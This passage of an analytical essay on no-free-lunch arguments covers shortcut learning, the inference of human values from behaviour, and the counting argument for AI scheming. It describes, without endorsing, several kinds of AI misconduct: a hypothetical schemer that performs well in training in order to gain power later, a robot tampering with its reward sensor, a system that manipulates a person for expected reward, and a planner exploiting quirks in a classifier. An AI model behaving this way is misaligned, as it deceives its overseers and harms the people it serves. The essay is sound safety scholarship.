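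This preference depends partly on the design of the network. In a ten-category version of the joined images, Teney and colleagues found that a ReLU network used only the digits, and that a different activation function made it rely more on the photographs. With enough training, the modified network still came to rely mainly on the digits. A trained network may also be hard to repair. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), early layers contribute to the problem mostly by encoding the misleading feature and later layers by losing the intended one, so no single layer is responsible.

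### When does a learner take the shortcut?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict the choice by treating learning as a search for the shortest full record of the training labels. The record consists of a rule and whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels from it. Their ideal learner picks the rule p that minimizes

L(p) + N × D(p)

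L(p) is the length of the rule in bits, and N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the rule's predictions instead of the best possible ones. The rule's length is counted only once, while the extra bits from inaccurate predictions add up with every example.

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. One rule, which labels any bird in front of water a water bird, takes 100 bits to describe and is right for 95 percent of the training photographs. Another rule, based on the bird's shape, takes 1,000 bits and is always right. These numbers are invented. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.286 bits per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule needs 100 + 286 = 386 bits in total and the shape rule needs 1,000, so the learner picks the background rule. With 10,000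 photographs, the background rule needs about 2,960 bits and the shape rule still needs 1,000, so the learner picks the shape rule.

The next table shows how many photographs it takes before the shape rule becomes the cheaper one.

| Share of training photographs in which the background gives the right label | Photographs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,900 |
| 95% | about 3,100 |
| 99% | about 11,100 |
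| 100% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the shape rule never makes up for its extra length, because no photograph from this source shows a duck on dry land.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or more. The digit's shape always indicated the right label, and its color did so 75 percent of the time. With few examples the networks relied on color, and with more they switched to shape. To predict the switching point, the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly the same kind of network learned it in isolation. Across experiments with different features and amounts of noise, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

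More data sometimes led networks away from the intended rule. In another experiment, researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85 percent of the time. Each image also had one of 100 patterns along its edge, which showed whether red meant a high or a low digit in that image. A network that memorized the patterns could predict even the flipped labels. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate number of examples, but with many examples they switched to the patterns. Increasing the number of patterns delayed this switch because the rule that used them became longer. Here the preference for simplicity favored the intended rule while the data were limited.

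The edge patterns also meet a stricter definition of a shortcut, from *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). It requires that, during training, the misleading feature carry information about the label that the intended feature lacks. The background in the last row of the bird table does not meet this definition, because someone who knows the bird's shape learns nothing more about the label from the water. The definition therefore excludes cases where a network relies on a misleading feature only because it is simpler.

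The compression account fits these experiments well, but the networks had only two hidden layers and the features were neatly separate. Even in this simple setting, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on diverse data could shorten the description of the intended rule, so that a network needs fewer examples to learn it instead of another rule, but they didn't test this.

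### Which image tasks benefit from more simplicity?

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied larger networks from CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures with text. They adjusted the networks' preference for simplicity by smoothing activation functions or rescaling internal signals. They checked the effect by measuring how strongly the networks responded to coarse features of an image compared with fine detail, then trained the networks further on particular tasks. The table gives results for a vision transformer, which processes images.

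| Task | Stronger preference | Unchanged | Weaker preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets (average accuracy) | 94.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Wildlife photographs (average score out of 100) | 35.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors (accuracy) | 17.3% | 21.7% | 22.6% |

The altered images contain tiny changes calculated from the network's gradients to make it fail. An even weaker preference for simplicity raised accuracy on them to 32.5 percent. The differences in the other two rows are small. Two networks of an older design did better on the wildlife photographs with a somewhat stronger preference. Chang and colleagues conclude that the best strength depends on both the task and the network. They suspect that a network can sort the low-resolution CIFAR images by coarse features but needs finer detail for the wildlife photographs.

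The gain on the newer CIFAR test sets is consistent with the experiments on shortcuts. These test sets contain new photographs of the same ten categories, so the coarse features probably still indicate the right label. A preference for simplicity helps after this kind of shift, but it hurts when the shift means the simple feature no longer predicts the label.

### Two rules that agree on every test

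Suppose the background and the bird's shape give the same label in every photograph the source supplies, and the network trains on 10,000 of them. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so Wilson's formula covers both. With 95 percent confidence, it correctly limits the error on new photographs from the same source to about 6 percent for the shortcut, the 100-bit background rule, and about 19 percent for the 1,000-bit shape rule. If the source changes so that half of each kind of bird appears in front of water, the background rule mislabels half the photographs, while the shape rule still labels them all correctly.

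The same restriction applies to the argument that real data suit simple models. It can explain why networks do well on new examples from the training distribution, but Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from failures on cases outside that distribution.

If two rules never disagree on cases from a given source, a larger test drawn from that source can't tell them apart. If they disagree once in 10,000 draws, a test of 1,000 fresh cases still has a 90 percent chance of containing no disagreement. Shah and colleagues warn that excellent scores on large and diverse test sets therefore give "a false sense of security". A trained agent presents the same problem if the same actions serve both its intended goal and a proxy throughout training.

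To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers need cases where the possible rules give different outputs. Teney and colleagues made one test set in which only the digits were informative and another in which only the photographs were. They could do this because they had put both features into the images themselves. With ordinary data, someone first has to think of the other rule, and the network's confidence may not reveal it. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks were just as confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one, so monitoring for unusual confidence would have missed the contradiction.

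## Can human values be inferred from behavior?

Two opposite accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behavior in every situation, so there may be no test case that distinguishes them.

The standard method for inferring preferences is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high total score from a reward function, which scores its actions. The inverse method starts from someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this method and a closely related one that economists use, for example, to predict how people will respond to a new tax. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and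 scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Inferring what people want from their actions requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. Researchers often assume that people usually choose well and that their mistakes are random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. This assumption is called noisy rationality. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what we can learn from behavior if we don't assume in advance how rational the person is.

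### Any preference fits any behavior

In their setup, a policy specifies what a person does in every possible situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward function form a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

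For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so the problem they identify doesn't come from a lack of data. Real observers see only a sample of behavior and face further uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, studies how behavior leaves open what an agent believes about the world, and therefore what it might do after a distribution shift.

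Researchers already knew that behavior doesn't fully determine a reward function, but the older ambiguities are milder. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what a person prefers. Other ambiguities disappear if we can watch the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant. However, such proofs assume that we know how the person plans. If we don't, observing more environments only makes the policy longer, and the one-line proof still applies.

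Suppose Mia wants to be healthy. She buys fruit, not cake, at the supermarket, but she eats cake at parties. The table gives four planner-reward pairs that predict exactly this behavior.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but gives in when cake is within reach | High for whatever keeps her healthy | She wants to be healthy and makes a mistake at parties |
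| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for buying fruit at the supermarket and for eating cake at parties, 0 for other actions | She always does what she wants |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for those same two actions, 0 for other actions | She always does what she least wants |
| Indifferent: buys fruit and eats cake at parties whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

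Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any policy without knowing anything about the person. The rational planner in the table maximizes only the immediate reward, but planning ahead wouldn't change its choices, because Mia's actions already earn the highest possible reward at every step.

Suppose someone now offers Mia a pill that removes her craving for cake, and she takes it. All four pairs still fit her behavior if the second reward function assigns 1 to taking the pill, the third assigns −1, and the indifferent planner has one more entry.

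The pairs have different implications for how an assistant should treat her. An assistant that accepted the first would keep cake out of her reach at parties, while one that accepted the second would serve it to her. One that accepted the third would try to stop her from doing anything she chooses to do, and one that accepted the fourth would have no reason to do anything.

We have to decide how probable each planner is before we can calculate how likely Mia's behavior would be if she wanted to be healthy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to another of Hume's arguments, that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

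### How much could a wrong guess cost?

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a no free lunch theorem for a similar problem, in which an agent's reward signal may be wrong. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The robot might distrust that reading and bake cakes instead, but if every kind of error is possible, the reading for baking cakes could be the wrong one.

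The damage from inferring the wrong values can be measured by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected if it had known the true reward function. A theorem shows that if any true reward function and any pattern of human errors are possible, then whatever an agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

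The proof resembles the pairing argument for learners. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the agent sees the same signal. The agent therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and over ten steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 10. Suppose that in each world the best possible total is 10 and the worst is 0. An agent that earns 7 in one world earns 3 in the other, so its regrets are 3 and 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is half the largest regret possible.

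Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to unknown preferences, treating the person's behavior as the unreliable signal. An assistant that picks one compatible reward function and maximizes it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. This result concerns the worst case, which includes the possibility that even the third account of Mia is true, and it doesn't show that a large loss is likely.

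### Adding a preference for simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a simplicity prior, the usual way around no free lunch theorems, doesn't exclude such strange accounts of Mia. They use Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex a pair is.

Suppose the shortest program for Mia's policy takes a million bits. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. If the instruction to do that takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can take fewer than 999,900 bits, since adding the instruction would otherwise give a program for the policy that is shorter than the shortest one. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy and a little extra code:

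- The indifferent pair needs an instruction to ignore the reward function and follow the policy, plus a reward function that is always zero.
- The rational pair needs a reward function that looks up what Mia does and returns 1 if the action matches, plus a planner that goes through the available actions and keeps the best one.
- The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with two minus signs.

If each of these additions also takes about 100 bits, all three degenerate pairs are within about 200 bits of the simplest possible pair, so a more accurate account of Mia can't be much simpler than they are.

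As in the number puzzle, which candidate counts as simplest depends on the programming language, and in some languages it would be the true account of Mia. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, meaning that converting any pair into one of its degenerate versions, or into the reversed version described below, adds at most c bits. The proof applies this condition to the simplest compatible pair. Its degenerate versions are at most c bits longer, so they are among the simplest too.

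The result depends heavily on the condition, and the proof doesn't show that any particular language meets it with a small c. Ordinary languages seem to, though, because the conversions need only simple operations such as a loop and a minus sign. A language that failed the condition in a way that helped infer values would need the answer built in. The paper acknowledges that there is still no accepted definition of a reasonable language.

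Other measures of complexity don't help much. Counting running time would barely penalize the indifferent pair, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The rational pair can also avoid running the policy separately for every action it considers, if its planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures, such as an account on which Mia is indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the rest.

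*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) makes a similar appeal to simplicity in psychology. It proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their social surroundings, and that what we call preferences arise in the process. The paper argues that Occam's razor favors this theory because it needs only one mechanism, whereas theories of rational choice need both a mechanism that maximizes utility and a utility function for every context. This argument measures simplicity by the number of mechanisms rather than by description length in bits, and the theory doesn't deny that people want things. Still, it shows that accounts of behavior without a basic reward function are of more than mathematical interest.

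### Reversing the preferences

Even an accurate account of Mia has an opposite that fits her behavior equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function the way p treats its negative. If p is Mia's true planner, then giving −p the negative of her true reward function produces her actual policy, because the two reversals cancel. On this account, Mia wants to be ill, but she is so bad at getting what she wants that she succeeds only briefly, at parties, and otherwise stays fairly healthy.

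The reversal adds only two minus signs, so in a c-reasonable language the two accounts differ in complexity by at most c bits. Even a small difference matters under a prior that halves with every extra bit. If the reversed account takes ten more bits, the original is about 1,000 times as probable. But the reversed account could be the shorter one in a language designed for minimizing loss functions, as engineers often do.

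If we only want to predict a program, the reversal may change nothing but the notation. A chess program that maximizes a score makes the same moves as one that minimizes the negative of that score, and it's hard to see what fact about the program would make one description correct and the other wrong. But the sign matters if an assistant takes the reward function from the pair and maximizes it, because the assistant will either protect Mia's health or ruin it. We could choose the sign using the fact that illness feels bad, which the policy doesn't contain.

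### What remains a conjecture

The results so far are proved, assuming the condition on the language holds. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person, one that fits human judgments about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are mostly qualitative because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

One argument is that such an account contains a lot of detail about mistakes. In one experiment cited as evidence, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. An account of a shopper must specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. However, the policy already includes the price the shopper would pay. The conjecture depends on how much information is needed beyond the policy, such as what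 the price would have been without the mistake.

They argue that people have to make many choices to supply that extra information, and that different people choose differently. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These studies are good evidence that the policy alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. They are weaker evidence that the extra information is complex, because 20 independent yes-or-no choices add only 20 bits, though 1,000 would add 1,000. The disagreement also shows that many accounts seem reasonable to someone, and the shortest of these might be quite short.

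The paper's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple procedure that turns behavior into preferences and haven't found one. The paper presents this as an indication, not a proof, that no such procedure exists.

The main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable account were among the simplest, the degenerate accounts and the reversed one would still be within c bits of it in complexity, so simplicity would not reliably identify it. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favors the wrong accounts.

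### How people read each other

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These are normative assumptions, which concern what someone prefers or what counts as their mistake. For example, most people assume that someone who trips on a staircase didn't want to fall. People probably share such assumptions easily because they have similar brains and can ask what they would want in the other person's place. An AI system doesn't automatically have these assumptions.

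Designers can build in normative assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will be sufficient. Nobody yet knows how many are needed. A single uncontroversial assumption can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which researchers assumed that the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what servers believed about each direction of serve, and they attributed poor choices to mistaken beliefs. If a player had taken a bribe to lose, the same method would wrongly attribute the player's deliberately poor choices to mistaken beliefs.

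Designers may also add assumptions without noticing. Suppose a company wants to filter out clickbait, meaning roughly posts that people click on but would rather not have seen. Click data covers only the first half of that definition, so the programmers label examples themselves, check what the filter removes, and correct apparent errors, relying each time on their own sense of what readers would rather not see. Unlike whether a picture shows a dog, whether a post is clickbait depends on the viewer's preferences. This process could produce a good filter because programmers and readers share many assumptions, but click data alone couldn't have produced it.

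The problem becomes harder when a system can change the behavior it learns from. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their purchases could mean either that they want the product or that the advertisement has overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small chance that a manipulated person truly wants what he pursues can favor manipulation. Suppose a system could get 5 units of reward by serving a man's present wants. It could instead make him pursue something very easy to provide, which would be worth 1,000 units if he truly wanted it and nothing otherwise. If the system assigns only a 1 percent probability to his truly wanting it, manipulating him has an expected value of 10 units, so a system that maximizes expected reward will do it.

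### Assumptions in recent methods

Recent methods for learning from imperfect people drop the assumption of perfect rationality but replace it with other assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains irrational behavior by imperfect memory and relies on a model of memory that the researchers choose in advance. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) assumes a planner with limited rationality to infer the intent behind a few demonstrations for a robot. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026) still assumes that some players are approximately optimal. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work has adapted these methods to people with limited rationality, and that identifying anyone's rewards and beliefs requires strong assumptions in advance.

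*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't require specifying how people plan. Instead, someone states a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. Suppose two delivery drivers each achieve at least 90 percent of what is possible. The method then rejects every reward function under which either driver does worse than that. Adding a driver never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions, and drivers with different strengths can narrow it a great deal even if none is close to optimal. The method did better than existing ones in small simulated worlds and in fine-tuning a language model.

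The declared limits are normative assumptions. Nobody can tell from a driver's routes alone that the driver achieves 90 percent of what is possible, because that depends on what the driver is trying to achieve. The guarantees hold only if the declared limits are correct. Data from any number of drivers also can't rule out a reward function that gives every action the same score, since every driver is optimal under it. This function is almost the same as the zero reward in the indifferent account of Mia, and Kim and colleagues need additional measures to avoid it.

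Knowing how a person plans may not be enough to infer their values either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers people who discount the future hyperbolically, which experiments suggest is closer to human behavior than the usual exponential discounting. In one example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefits afterward have a value of 30. The person gives full weight to the present step, half weight to the next and a third to the one after. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home.

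It isn't obvious which of these two preferences an assistant should serve, and choosing between them requires another normative assumption. Skalse and Abate also prove that the behavior of people who discount this way generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, even when the observer knows how they discount.

A reward function that fits behavior perfectly can also be useless in a new environment. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits any behavior and closely resembles the rational account of Mia. They also describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot, trained to imitate expert behavior, failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A version trained with a method that tries to separate the expert's reward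 from the features of the environment learned to crawl. Better methods do produce rewards that carry over, but the guarantee for this one requires a predictable environment, a reward that doesn't depend on the agent's action, and an expert demonstrator.

### Is speech just more behavior?

People also say what they want, and Mia might say at breakfast that she wishes she ate less cake at parties. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speaking is an action like any other, so her remark doesn't formally rule out any of the four accounts. On the rational account, for example, she gets a reward for saying it, perhaps because she enjoys sounding responsible.

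It does make the missing assumption much easier to state. If we assume that what people say calmly about their own mistakes is usually true, Mia's remark is strong evidence for the first account and against the other three. Most people would accept this assumption, and it covers far more cases than a list of individual biases would. But the assumption needs qualifications. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, so someone has to decide which statements count.

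Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about richer data. A robot that learns only from its own sensor can't discover that the shower reading is wrong, but it can learn this outside the shower from a story or a supervisor's assessment. They find that learning from stories and learning from a supervisor's careful evaluation of some situations are safer than the other methods they compare. However, all their positive results assume that the designers have made some situations free of error and that errors elsewhere are limited in number, so more sources of information help only if the system can trust some of them.

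The theorem doesn't rule out judgment prediction, since a system can learn to predict what people say about values without knowing what they want. A normative assumption is needed only to treat the predicted statements as evidence of what people want. (Whether models can learn correctly from judgments that are themselves flawed is a separate question.)

### Looking inside the person

The process that produces the behavior is another possible source of information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls rather than folds. Two exactly opposite reward functions could explain her choice. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is probably stronger.

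If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to tell. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half.

This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns only what a person does. But it works only if we know that the part of the program labeled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A human brain has no such labels, so we would first need to work out what its internal states mean, which would probably require further assumptions.

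### A different limit with the same name

Even if people could report what they want honestly and without mistakes, a group would still have to reach agreement. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses the phrase "No-Free-Lunch" for a limit on how efficiently a group can do this. In this model, N agents, both humans and AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives until their expectations for each objective differ by at most ε, with high probability. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits proportional to at least

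M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead.

The recommendation is sensible, but the formula alone justifies the word "intractable" only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. With 10 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, times an unknown constant. Nayebi's stronger warnings are about objectives as numerous as the possible states of a complicated task, and about agents with limited computing power, for which the known methods can take an astronomically long time.

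Nayebi's result has little in common with the other no free lunch theorems except the name. It doesn't average over possible targets, and it has no unknown planner that maps what the agents think to what they report. Nayebi also proves that fully rational agents reach agreement, with high probability, after a finite number of messages, whereas in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, no amount of observation is enough to infer an agent's values without a normative assumption.

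## Is the intended goal simpler than its rivals?

Developers can also reward a system for acting as they intend, without first inferring what people want. Training then favors goals that lead to high reward. Many goals would do that, and most of them are not the intended one, so, according to the counting argument, a trained system probably has some other goal. Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in detail in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023).

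### Which goals earn high reward?

Carlsmith gives the example of a system trained to collect gold coins. It might end up wanting gold coins, as intended, or it might want the reward itself. If every round gold object in training was a coin, it might want round gold objects instead. All three goals are fairly specific, because each has to match the reward closely throughout training.

A schemer, in Carlsmith's terminology, is a system that does well in training to gain power later. Suppose a system is being trained to collect coins but wants the future to contain as many paperclips as possible. If it understands that it is in training, and expects good performance now to protect its goal and let it make paperclips later, it will collect coins. The same reasoning works for staples and almost any other long-term goal. Far more goals therefore lead to good performance through scheming than without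 it, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith thinks is uncertain. Once a system starts collecting coins for the sake of paperclips, a staple goal would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't stop training from replacing the paperclip goal with the staple goal. A system that foresaw this would have less reason to collect the coins.

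An older, cruder argument compares all aligned goals with all misaligned ones. Carlsmith answers that most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, yet people build cars. The argument about schemers at least partly avoids this mistake by counting only the goals that would earn high reward.

### Strict and hazy versions

The strict version of the argument treats every model that earns high reward as an equally likely result of training. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training may favor one whole class of models. Suppose Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one. If he is equally likely to visit each restaurant, he has a 91 percent chance of eating Chinese food. But Bob may like Mexican food better, and if we don't know his tastes, a guess closer to 50 percent seems sensible.

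Training may easily overcome even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals that earn high reward. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But gradient descent responds to differences in performance, so it removes schemers only if scheming makes performance worse. Carlsmith thinks it may, because a schemer has to work out that it should play along and keep checking for a chance to stop.

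Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a system performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since that requires one particular goal. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that actually influences his view.

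In his summary, *New report*, Carlsmith estimates a 25 percent or so chance that a somewhat-better-than-human system would be scheming. He assumes that developers used the standard methods of 2023 on long real-world tasks, and that the system pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He bases a substantial part of the estimate on something close to the counting argument, and says he is "just pulling" the number from his gut.

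### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, it would practically always produce a network that fails on new problems, but real networks do generalize.

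Belrose and Pope take the same uniform average as the no free lunch theorems, but they average over learned functions with the target fixed, whereas the theorems average over targets with the learner's answer fixed. Either way, the learned function and the target agree on a given unseen addition problem in exactly 1 of 19,999 cases. Networks do learn to add, so training doesn't weight functions equally. Anyone who weights goals equally needs a separate reason to think that training does too.

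Networks can also represent the bad functions, as the experiments with random labels showed. Belrose and Pope cite another experiment, in which networks were rewarded for failing on held-back examples. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new cases, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent, even though bad solutions were nearby.

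In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges also connects the theorems with arguments about AI goals, and compares both to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Gyges traces this kind of argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on the size of "mind design space". Yudkowsky pointed out that any claim about all the minds that a trillion bits can specify has 2^(one trillion) chances to be false. Gyges replies that developers start from human data and existing systems and change them in fairly small steps, rather than drawing minds at random.

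These objections show that we can't infer what training will find from the size of a space alone, but they don't show that training will find the intended goal. A network that has only memorized its examples fails on new problems from the same source. But a schemer can pass any such test, and so can a system that wants round gold objects if every such object in the test is a coin. Networks' success at addition is therefore evidence against weighting all hypotheses equally, but only weak evidence about which of several goals with the same training behavior a system will acquire.

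### Are goals the right things to count?

The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle because its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, the principle assigns any event a probability of 50 percent if we divide the possibilities into the event happening and not happening.

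*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. The paradox concerns the probability that a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The probability is undefined until we specify how the line is chosen, and the share of goals that are safe depends in the same way on how we list the goals.

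One commenter on that essay replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of nearly any list of goals, unless someone builds the desired answer into the list. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author pointed out that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution made legs common among intelligent animals. The author argued that the selection process is what matters, but accepted that counting provides some evidence when we know little about that process.

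The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to causes. Under that rule, if a system's goal causes its behavior, we may count goals but not behaviors, and the comparison with addition fails because it counts behaviors. Belrose and Pope answer that a network learns many habits that apply in particular contexts, and that "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior rather than its cause. They don't expect training to produce a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents could change while the rest of the system stayed the same, because machinery that can pursue any goal needs more resources than machinery specialized for one task.

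They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not be what the system pursues. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the planner could choose among vastly more plans, it would exploit quirks of the classifier rather than blackmail the hospital's management. It would find plans such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

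Carlsmith also expects goals and skills to be hard to separate. *Scheming AIs* describes a hypothetical altruist who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him stack better. He would probably end up caring about bricks. This counts against the idea that a schemer could keep its original goal while training improved only its skills.

But the original problem remains even if goals are tangled. Belrose and Pope discuss a frog that snaps at flies in a place where the small black dots it sees are usually flies. They see no need to decide whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots, as long as it behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. If someone starts throwing black pellets, however, the frog will either snap at them or not, whatever we call its goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that we don't yet know which of a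 system's learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

### Counting weight settings instead of functions

Another reply is that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. In the discussion of their essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others argue that we should count settings of a network's weights, or programs, because simple functions correspond to more of these than complex functions do.

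Suppose a machine has 1,000 bits of memory (all sizes here are invented). A program for addition takes 200 bits and works whatever the other 800 contain, so 2^800 settings of the memory add correctly. A lookup table takes 600 bits to store the training examples, and the other 400 determine its answers to new problems. All the lookup tables together therefore have 2^400 settings, and the settings that add correctly outnumber them by 2^400 to one. By this count, the machine should generalize, which is consistent with the preference for simple functions that researchers have measured in small untrained networks.

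Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, argues that this way of counting still favors unintended goals. "The goal is helpfulness" is one entry in a long list that also includes "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is also shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Unlike a lookup table, a schemer doesn't have to store any answers, because it can work out the right answer to each training problem whatever its goal is.

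However, the ability to scheme may take up memory too. Suppose each extra bit halves a program's weight, and helpfulness takes 20 bits to specify, while schemers can have any goal and so need no bits to specify one. If reasoning about when to pretend to be helpful takes 30 bits, the schemers have a combined weight of 2^−30 and the helpful program has a weight of 2^−20, so the helpful program is about 1,000 times as probable. If the system already needs that reasoning for its ordinary tasks, schemers need no extra bits and are about a million times as probable as the helpful program.

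Byrnes assumes something close to the second case, because the concern is powerful systems that can already plan and deceive. He grants that if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting goals is negligible evidence of danger. He also notes that deception takes more computation than honesty, a difference that program length doesn't measure. Nobody has measured either quantity, and in this example they matter more than the number of goals.

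Another objection is that we can't infer probabilities by counting possibilities that have different weights. Suppose a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true probability of heads is close to 0.6. Defenders of the counting argument correctly reply that many improbable alternatives can add up to a large probability. But the total depends on the weights, so defenders have to justify the weights they use.

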